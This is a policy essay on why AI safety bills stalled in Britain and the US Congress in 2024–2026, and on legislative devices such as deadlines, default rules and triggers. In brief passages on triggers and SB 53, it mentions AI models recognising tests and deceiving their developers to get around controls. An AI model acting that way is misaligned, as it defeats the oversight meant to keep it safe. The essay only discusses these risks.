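A bill can stall if its sponsors don't agree on a text, a committee doesn't deal with it, or whoever controls the timetable doesn't find time for a vote. In the United States the president can also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A British government with a majority controls most of the House of Commons timetable, so a bill that ministers really want will almost always pass, and the hard part is getting them to settle on a text.

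### Britain's promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The party won the election that July. Two weeks later, the new government set out its plans for the next session of Parliament in the King's Speech. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but its list of bills did not include one on AI.

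In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law would come in 2025 and would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but now wanted to wait until at least the summer, to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle had dropped a short bill on the most powerful models in favour of a "comprehensive" one that would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next parliamentary session.

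Ministers combined the AI safety rules with copyright, which AI companies and the creative industries were already fighting over bitterly, so the safety rules had to wait for that fight to end. O'Donoghue and Rabin's procrastinator similarly skips a worthwhile small task because she plans to do a bigger one.

By October 2025 the plan had apparently shrunk again. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that its consultation was rumoured to have slipped into the new year. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT. Ministers had published no draft, so nobody outside government could tell which version of the plan was current.

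Members of the House of Lords were still asking for an AI bill in June 2026. Lord Holmes suggested one that would cover all sectors. Another peer wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence on the proposals first (debate record, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The committee might well improve the bill, but it would also add a stage to the process, which had not yet started.

Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, and in September his government declined to back one bill and received a request for another. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Without government support, a bill from an ordinary MP seldom gets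 enough debating time to become law.

Six days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, made a broader request. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it called for a law covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator with the power to enforce it. This was a far larger bill than the one Labour had promised in 2024. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists members from both Houses and three parties.

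The government said that month that it did not need a new regulator. Lord Wood, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". This approach makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device but works poorly for frontier models. Some of their dangers arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, before there is a point of use for a regulator to oversee.

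Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went further at Labour's conference. He said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position". The law does not forbid training as such, but a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners.

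Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts for using its pictures, but had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Most of the frontier models used in Britain come from American companies, so a rule about where companies may copy training data cannot replace a safety law.

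Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government let the deadline for answering the committee pass without making any commitments. The government answered on 20 November and again emphasised existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### The Manchester Compact

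Ten days after that reply, Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes the G20 will adopt when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

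- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. When MPs asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. According to Business Quarter, he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit, but there was no timetable for a bill.

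If the bill has to wait for the compact, its timing depends on other countries. The G20 normally works by consensus, and its members include the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on this but needs the support of both. In September, Burnham offered Britain to the UN General Assembly as an "honest broker" on AI standards. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If Burnham strictly insists that the compact come first, a US refusal could delay the British law.

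Nothing obliges him to keep to this condition. It isn't written into law, unlike the condition that has kept the Easter Act out of force since 1928, and Parliament can pass a bill whenever ministers bring one. But time is short even if the summit succeeds. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, so a government that began work on a bill after November 2027 would have less than two years to consult on it, draft it, pass it and bring it into force.

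There is a reasonable argument for Burnham's order, because companies can afford to withhold products from a market of Britain's size, and a law that matched an international standard would be cheaper to obey. The argument is much weaker for the second and third guardrails. Britain could act alone to require incident reports and independent checks from any company that sells there, as it already can for other products. If it did, it would also have a text to show its guests in Manchester.

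The AI Security Institute's advice is hard to reconcile with waiting a year. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models. De Zoete and Burnikell were "highly uncertain" how this would turn out, but warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

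Burnham's government is moving ahead with one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require firms that run essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham told MPs that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had probably been carried out with AI tools. The government promised to pass the bill and to add a commitment to review whether government services should come under the same rules. By its own count, it also has £500 million of new money for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. As in Kingdon's account of policy windows, an attack drew attention to AI and helped a bill that was already written. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not cover the wider problems with AI.

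Since 2024 British ministers have given several reasons for delaying an AI bill: they wanted to align with Washington, settle copyright at the same time, rely on existing regulators, rely on copyright law, and now agree principles with the G20. Each reason has some merit. But the bill has remained stalled while the reason has changed about five times, which suggests that none of them was the main obstacle. The changes have a partly innocent explanation, since Labour has replaced its prime minister and its technology ministers, and new people bring new reasons. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) remarks that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, his timeline could also shift dramatically.

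### Autumn 2026 in Congress

Urgency was not enough to get an AI law through the US Congress in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei said the AI industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation, Stanciuc reports. Public support for safety standards was high, and AI companies had been disclosing incidents for months.

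Senators had also been negotiating before the call. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described a dispute over how far the bill should go. One idea was a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

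The people who could have arranged a vote did not think they needed one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes their reactions in the days after the companies' call. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should". Johnson's reply overlooks why the companies were asking, which was that each said it wanted a slowdown but could not count on its rivals to join one.

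Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at a Tuesday policy lunch. Rick Scott of Florida listed other unfinished work, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Some House Democrats wanted House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by the Senate's last week before the November elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

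On 29 September the negotiators admitted that they were stuck. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saying that any committee vote would have to come in the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. Trump and the AI companies reached their voluntary accord at the end of the same month. The talks had already stalled by then, so the accord cannot have been the cause, although senators had known for two weeks that a White House meeting was coming. But it gave anyone who wanted to delay a new reason to wait and see how the companies' promises worked out.

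### Where each bill stopped

| Main sponsors | What the bill would do | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Set a federal standard; text unpublished in September | Drafting: no agreement between the parties, so no committee vote |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; displace state laws on AI development for three years | Before the floor: too little support, partly because of the effect on state laws |
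| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks such as loss of control | Floor time: the sponsors pressed for a vote and did not get a date |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Before the floor: too little support |
| Kennedy | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Floor: needed every senator's consent |
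| Warner | 45 days' access to models before release | Floor: a Republican objection |
| Sanders | Ban superintelligence | Floor time: no timetable for a vote |

The first bill matters most, because John Thune leads the Republican majority in the Senate and decides what reaches the floor. He called it the "right approach" but doubted that it would advance. Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had already got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it died when that Congress ended. That earlier approval makes it harder to blame the failure on drafting alone. The disagreement was about how strict the bill should be.

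The next obstacle was committee jurisdiction. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would give the work to the Commerce Department, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to the Energy Department and the Lieu–Moran bill to Homeland Security. Different committees oversee these departments, so choosing a department also decides which members of Congress will control AI policy for years. Lori Trahan argued for Commerce because its work would be visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". By late November, according to Faisal's report, these disputes over jurisdiction were stalling the whole bipartisan effort. Such disputes can delay a bill even when every committee wants one, and each chair has more to lose by giving way when the law is important.

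Two senators tried to bypass the committees through unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a debate or a recorded vote unless a senator objects. John Kennedy planned to use it for his kill switch bill because he thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session as well (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Mark Warner tried it for his AI safety bill, but a Republican objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time, so the Senate evidently had time for bills that nobody opposed.

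The Warner bill was modest. An executive order in June had already invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and Warner wanted to write 45 days into law. He said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", and an unprecedented appeal from the industry was apparently not enough to make it act.

No bill got far enough for Trump to veto. His opposition probably stopped some of them earlier, since a majority leader has little reason to use floor time and divide his own party before an election over a bill the president would refuse to sign. Even a bill with sponsors from both parties can stall if the few leaders who schedule votes don't support it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

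Less than three weeks passed between Amodei's call and the end of September, which is too short a time to show that urgency never works. No major American law on a new subject moves that fast. Congress passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. But in autumn 2026, alarm alone could not settle the questions that already divided the negotiators: how strict the rules should be, who should enforce them and what should happen to state laws. Legislators would have needed to settle those in a quieter year.

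### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out what he wanted Congress to pass. The plan would require risk assessments and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. It would also place outside evaluators within AI companies and let the government block training it judged too dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause.

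David Sacks, the White House adviser, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture. The objection is partly right about the assessments and audits. Anthropic already does much of this work, so a law requiring it would raise its competitors' costs more than its own. A revenue threshold would exempt start-ups but not a large rival that had chosen to spend less on safety, and the law is meant to make such a rival spend more.

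Regulatory capture is a poor description of the other two parts. The mandatory wait would fall hardest on whichever company was ahead, giving those behind it two or three months to catch up. An administration that has been hostile to Anthropic's views could use the power to block training against the company. A firm that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either measure, unless it expected Congress to drop both and keep the audits. Checking the final text would guard against that.

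The charge of regulatory capture is also politically useful, whether or not it is true. It gives opponents of a safety law a reason to wait even when the industry supports the law. When the industry opposes it, they can argue for waiting by saying the law would ruin the industry.

### Three states that passed laws

While Congress negotiated, New York, California and Illinois passed binding rules on frontier AI. The dates and duties below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for New York and California, and from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois.

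| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |

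The New York law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it exempts start-ups. Illinois was the first state to require audits. These laws are strong evidence that governments will not put off frontier AI rules for ever. They cover the most important companies, several of which are based in California, and each state went further than the last in at least one respect.

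The states also passed their laws without the level of alarm seen in autumn 2026. Governor Newsom signed California's law a year before the company leaders called for a slowdown. That alarm was not enough to produce a federal law.

The Obernolte–Trahan bill would also have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it stalled in Washington while California and New York enacted much the same requirement, so the content of the laws does not explain the difference. The states had fewer places where a bill could stop. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three, and none of their senates has the US Senate's 60-vote threshold for most contested bills. State legislatures also don't have to choose between the Energy Department and Homeland Security, and governors are not responsible for the race with China.

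Even under one-party control, California and New York weakened their bills before they became law. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned with a narrower bill focused on transparency, and the leading companies had already promised to do much of what it required. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Governor Hochul negotiated the maximum down to $1 million before she signed. None of the three laws bars a company from building or releasing a dangerous model, as Labour's "binding regulation" or Amodei's plan might. They are closer to the rules for gathering evidence that Casper and colleagues recommend passing first.

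### How preemption can leave a gap

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state laws. Companies have good reason to want preemption, since one national rule is easier to comply with than fifty state rules. Many Democrats will accept it in exchange for a strong federal standard. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

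The danger is that Congress could block state AI laws before it passes federal ones. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Had the ban become law, it would have blocked enforcement of SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

A bill that does contain federal rules can temporarily have the same effect. Suppose Congress passed a law in March 2027 that immediately displaced state rules for three years and gave the Commerce Department 18 months to write the federal duties. California's and New York's duties would lapse that month, and no binding rule would replace them until September 2028. If the department were two years late, the three years would end before the federal duties began. Drafters can avoid this with one sentence saying that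 state laws lapse only when the federal duties apply. Checking a preemption bill for such a sentence is a good way to tell whether its sponsors want a national standard or only want to end the state ones.

Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought some of the same result without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and on threats to the states' federal funding. Even if a state's law survives, companies may put off complying until the lawsuits end. Legislators elsewhere may also decide that a bill is not worth the risk to their budgets, though the order did not stop New York or Illinois.

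State laws may also be the best hope for a federal one, because each new one makes delay in Congress more expensive for companies. If the administration succeeded in striking those laws down, the industry would lose much of its reason to want a deal in Congress.

### December 2026

Following the elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Thune and Johnson will no longer set the timetables. These changes remove the obstacle that stopped several of the bills.

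Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and most contested bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. The committee disputes were about power more than party, so new chairs may continue them. Any bill that Congress has not passed will die when its term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and its sponsors will have to start again with new texts and new committees.

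## National laws and bodies designed to prevent delay

A commitment device works only if undoing it hurts the people in power more than delay benefits them. In the earlier example, acting at once cost a government 10, while waiting a year seemed to cost 7, so a device has to add more than 3 to the cost of waiting. The extra cost also has to come soon, because a government that counts future costs at half their value treats a penalty of 5 next year as only 2.5. A penalty that arrives a year later has to exceed 6, or 12 if a court imposes it only half the time.

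Most of the tools legislatures have tried to prevent delay come from environmental and financial law, where there are decades of results. AI laws include some of them, usually in a weak form.

### Deadlines for regulators

When a legislature leaves the details of a law to an agency, the agency can put off writing them. The US Congress sometimes sets a deadline. *Agency Delay* (Hickey, 2018), a report for Congress's research service, cites a study of rules from 1988 to 2003 in which agencies met their deadlines only 27% of the time. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) reports that they were 386 days late on average.

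The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has missed more deadlines than most agencies. *Clean Air Act* (2005), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counts 338 EPA duties under a 1990 law that were due by April 2005. The agency had completed 256 of them late, including 94 that were more than two years late. Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006) reports that the agency had met 12 of the 453 requirements in its programme on toxic air pollutants on time, although 150 of the others were not yet due.

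An agency can also keep postponing a deadline while the law stays on the books. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which told federal agencies to refuse identity cards that fell short of new standards. According to *Compelling Compliance* (2024), the first deadline was in 2008 and the newest in May 2025, 17 years later.

Hickey reports that deadlines speed up rules by about 100 days on average, in a process that typically takes about 500. Deadlines also make it easier to sue over delays. Without a deadline, a court asks whether the delay is "unreasonable", and in 1984 a court excused a five-year delay by the telecommunications regulator.

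American courts disagree about whether they must force an agency to act once it has missed a legal deadline. In 1999 a federal appeals court in Denver ordered the government to act on protecting a small fish, the Rio Grande silvery minnow, because the law said that courts "shall" compel overdue action. The appeals court in Washington had been more lenient in 1991. The drug regulator admitted repeatedly missing a 180-day deadline for generic medicines, but the judges saw no point in moving one company to the front of the queue when that would push the others back. Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, conclude that the courts have no coherent framework for deciding such cases.

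Winning in court has limited value because a judge can order an agency to write a rule but cannot dictate its contents. Still, agencies meet nearly 80% of deadlines set by courts and less than half of those set by Congress, according to R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines*. This is probably partly because a judge hears how long the agency needs before choosing a date. Congress has to guess, and after a crisis it tends to guess too low. According to Wu, Dodd-Frank required more than 400 financial rules within a year, and agencies had written 224 of them by May 2023.

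A deadline alone does poorly on the test because the penalty for missing it is uncertain, comes late and falls on the agency's lawyers. Wu suggests offering a reward instead, such as less strict court review for an agency that finishes on time. A reward worth more than 3 would pass the test just as a penalty would, as long as the agency loses it by finishing late. Wu thinks this could help an agency that is short of staff, but perhaps never one that disagrees with the law. It would do little under an administration that opposes AI regulation, and less strict review would also let more bad rules survive.

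The wording of the duty matters as much as the date. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Interior Department began to review its environmental procedures and had not finished six years later. A court refused to intervene in 2017 because the department only had to "continue to review" them. California's SB 53 has a firmer deadline, but only for advice. It requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess the law's main definitions "on or before January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and to send recommendations to the Legislature, which can ignore them.

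National governments and other EU institutions can sue the European Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. Sweden won in 2015, but the Commission did not adopt the first criteria until 2017. Despite the clear win, the rule came almost four years late, which is a long time in frontier AI development.

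### Default rules

A default rule, which American lawyers call a "hammer", applies automatically if officials fail to act by a deadline. Industry then faces a rule, often a harsher one than the agency would have written, instead of staying unregulated as it would if the agency missed an ordinary deadline.

Congress used hammers on a large scale in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. The law required the EPA to set standards for how companies must treat each kind of hazardous waste before disposing of it on land. If the agency missed the deadline for a waste, companies could not dispose of that waste on land unless they could show that it would not spread. Porter (1986), who ran the EPA's waste office, counted 72 deadlines in the amendments and called the hammers "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

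The EPA only just met the main deadlines. The ban on solvents and dioxins was to start after 8 November 1986, and the agency issued its rule on 7 November. Needleman (1994), in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, dates the last large set of standards to 8 May 1990, the day of the final deadline. The EPA set no treatment standard in time for liquid wastes containing certain metals or cyanide, and Congress's own limits took effect on 8 July 1987.

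For wastes that the EPA identified as hazardous after 1984, the same law set a six-month deadline but "no automatic prohibition", according to EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Certain "California List" Hazardous Wastes* (1987). The agency missed these deadlines. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* reports that an environmental group sued, the agency agreed to a new schedule, and the resulting rules came out between 1991 and 1998. The agency was therefore years late without the threat of an automatic prohibition, though it had been on time with one when doing the same work under the same statute. The comparison is imperfect because six months is much less than a rule usually takes.

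Strict deadlines can weaken rules and take time from an agency's other work. Needleman writes that time constraints and the hammers led the EPA to let companies dilute some wastes until they no longer counted as hazardous, although it knew that toxic substances could remain. In 1992 a court overturned parts of that rule. The agency could also postpone a ban where the country had too little capacity to treat a waste. Hickey describes a similar problem at the Food and Drug Administration. Under a 1990 law, the agency's proposed food labeling rules would become binding if it did not issue final ones within 24 months. The agency largely met the deadline, but it neglected other duties and had little time to settle some scientific questions.

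Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that hammers also change how companies behave. Dodd-Frank contained strict mortgage standards that would take effect 18 months after a new consumer agency opened, unless the agency wrote its own. Lenders supplied data and arguments, the agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. When a later lawsuit threatened the agency, mortgage lenders asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules. Dodd-Frank also told regulators to write a rule on bankers' pay within nine months, but it included no hammer for that rule, and regulators have never finished it.

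Lipton's other comparison is less convincing. The same Act required the Federal Reserve to cap the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases but did not specify a figure. The Fed proposed 12 cents, settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, and has been in court over the cap for much of the time since. Lipton thinks fear of a lawsuit from the banks may have raised the cap. But the lawsuits came from merchants who wanted a lower cap, and a default figure in the statute might not have deterred them, though it would at least have left some cap in place whatever the judges decided.

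In the war-of-attrition model, a strict default means companies also lose by waiting, so they have a reason to ask for a workable rule.

Default rules of this kind are hard to find in AI law. The European Commission's first proposal to delay the high-risk duties set latest possible start dates for them, which is one element of a hammer. The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to write substitute specifications when official standards are late, but does not require it to.

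Under SB 53, California can let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. If the federal rule stops being as strict, the state's emergency office "shall revoke" the arrangement, and California's reporting duty applies again. This modest fallback is not fully automatic, because the office still has to act.

A federal law could go further by using state rules as its default. Congress did this in 1984, when it took some of its default waste limits from California's regulations to avoid years of litigation over the right figures. The new law could apply SB 53's duties nationwide unless the Commerce Department issues its own within 18 months. This would also prevent federal preemption from leaving a period with no rules.

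### Triggers

A trigger starts a duty when something measurable happens, so it doesn't require officials to agree on a date. A 1991 US law created one for banks. If a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or put it under outside control. Congress wanted to stop regulators from giving failing banks more time, as they had done in the 1980s at great cost to taxpayers.

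In 2011 Congress's auditor found that these triggers had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the financial crisis. The main problem was that capital is a lagging indicator, calculated from a bank's own accounts, which record bad loans late. By the time a bank reached the trigger, much of the money was often already gone. A trigger for AI would also depend heavily on figures from the company it restrains.

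| Trigger | Who measures it | How a developer can contest or avoid it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The developer, from its own records | Train just below the line | Better methods need less computing power |
| Abilities shown in tests | The developer or an outside tester | Dispute the test, or test without much effort | Models outgrow tests or recognise them |
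| A harmful incident | Usually the developer, which learns of it first | Deny that the model caused the harm | New failures may not fit the definition |

AI laws mostly base their thresholds on computing power because it is easy to calculate and a company can estimate it before training begins. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, and they then face stricter duties unless they persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. SB 53 applies to models trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A similar threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order lasted fifteen months before his successor revoked the order, which required only a signature.

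If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. A developer could then match it while staying far below California's threshold. Something like this had already happened when SB 53 passed. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that rivalled leading American ones, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by common estimates, which is below even the European threshold.

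SB 53 adds a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for its heaviest duties. This exempts both small firms and any start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet from these duties. Such a start-up would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model.

Somebody therefore has to keep a threshold up to date. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later analysis shows that legislators reduced this power to guidance from the Department of Technology, so the Legislature now has to pass another bill to update the definition. The EU's threshold is easier to update, but also easier to weaken, because the Commission can amend it as long as neither Parliament nor the Council objects.

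A trigger based on abilities would be closer to what worries legislators. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, but lets each company choose its own. A government that wanted a stronger trigger would have to name the test and appoint someone other than the developer to run it. It would also have to decide whether the duty applies while a developer appeals the result, since suspending it would give every developer a reason to appeal.

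Incidents are the easiest trigger for the public to understand, but laws can define them narrowly. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is a separate category, but the behaviour has to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer judges first. Many of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 might not have qualified. Reporting an incident also doesn't require the developer to do anything further, such as pause the model until someone has found the cause.

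### Britain's Climate Change Act

With the Climate Change Act 2008, the British government tried to bind itself and its successors. The Act originally required greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 to be 80% below their 1990 level, and since 2019 it has required net zero. Parliament also approves a carbon budget, a cap on total emissions, for each five-year period about twelve years before the period starts. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends each cap and reports on progress every year. Ministers can reject a recommended cap but must publish their reasons, and they must respond to the yearly report by 15 October.

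The long lead time takes advantage of present bias. A government gives up little by voting for a cap that will restrict a later government, which would have to change the law in public to escape it.

Britain met its first three budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The Act was only partly responsible. The financial crisis and the pandemic also cut emissions, and coal power would have declined somewhat without the Act.

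Courts have enforced the duty to plan. In 2022 a High Court judge ruled the British government's net zero strategy unlawful, partly because the minister who approved it had not been told how much each policy would contribute. The policies with figures added up to only about 95% of the cuts needed for the 2033–37 carbon budget. In 2024 another judge rejected the replacement because the minister had wrongly assumed that every policy would succeed in full. A third plan followed in October 2025. Neither judge ordered ministers to adopt any particular policy. Britain has not yet missed a carbon budget, so nobody knows what a court would do if that happened.

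Governments found ways to delay without changing the target. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, and Labour later restored the 2030 date. Ministers also left the Climate Change Committee without a permanent chair for about two years. The Act lets them carry the unused part of one period's emissions limit into the next.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, so when its directors warned Burnham about AI that helps to build its successors, no law obliged him to publish a reply. In the EU, a scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

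California comes closest on paper, since its Department of Technology "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" the definitions in SB 53. If the Legislature had to vote on those recommendations within six months, the arrangement would resemble the British system. New York gave more power to its new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write its own rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but a governor who disliked them could appoint someone else to run the department.

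### Central banks

Kydland and Prescott, who gave the flood plain example, also applied time inconsistency to inflation. A government promises stable prices so that workers will accept modest wages. Once wages are fixed, it is tempted to let prices rise, because that temporarily creates jobs. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages, and the country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs.

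In 1985 the American economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Let *w* be the weight the banker puts on low inflation relative to high output, and *k* the amount by which politicians would like output to exceed what the economy can sustain. In a simple version of the model:

average inflation = *k*/*w*

share of an economic shock that falls on output = *w*/(1 + *w*)

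If *k* is 2, the results are as follows.

| Weight on low inflation (*w*) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that falls on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | one third |
| 1 | 2% | half |
| 4 | 0.5% | four fifths |

A central banker who is stricter on inflation brings it down but lets recessions do more damage. Rogoff concluded that society should choose a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does, but not only about inflation.

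The evidence is reasonably consistent with the idea that independence helps central banks control inflation. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation may produce both the independent bank and the low inflation. If he is right, an independent AI regulator would last only where some powerful group wanted it to.

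A politician who can replace an independent body's officials can also weaken its independence without changing the law. In August 2025 Trump became the first president to try to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, Lisa Cook.

The larger difficulty for AI is the lack of a target that would show whether a regulator is doing its job well. The Bank of England aims for 2% inflation, which is measured every month, and if it misses by more than one percentage point, its governor has to write a public letter explaining why. An AI regulator could aim for "no catastrophe", but in most years a careless regulator would meet that target too. A target for the number of reported incidents would be worse, because a regulator that got companies to report honestly would see the number rise and seem to be failing.

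A legislature could instead set targets for the work itself, such as requiring the regulator to test every model above a threshold before release and publish the results within 30 days. Anyone could check whether the regulator had done this. Such targets measure effort rather than safety, so the regulator might meet them while passing dozens of models with tests that miss the real danger. This would still be better than having a regulator that cannot require tests.

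### Objections

A legislature can repeal what it passed. No British parliament can bind the next, and in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if it won power. But a device only has to make delay cost more than 3, and a public repeal may well cost that much, since it involves a debate, a recorded vote and companies that have already paid to comply. The EU's legislators moved the AI Act's dates in about eight months, which suggests that the cost can be lower than it looks, especially before a rule has taken effect.

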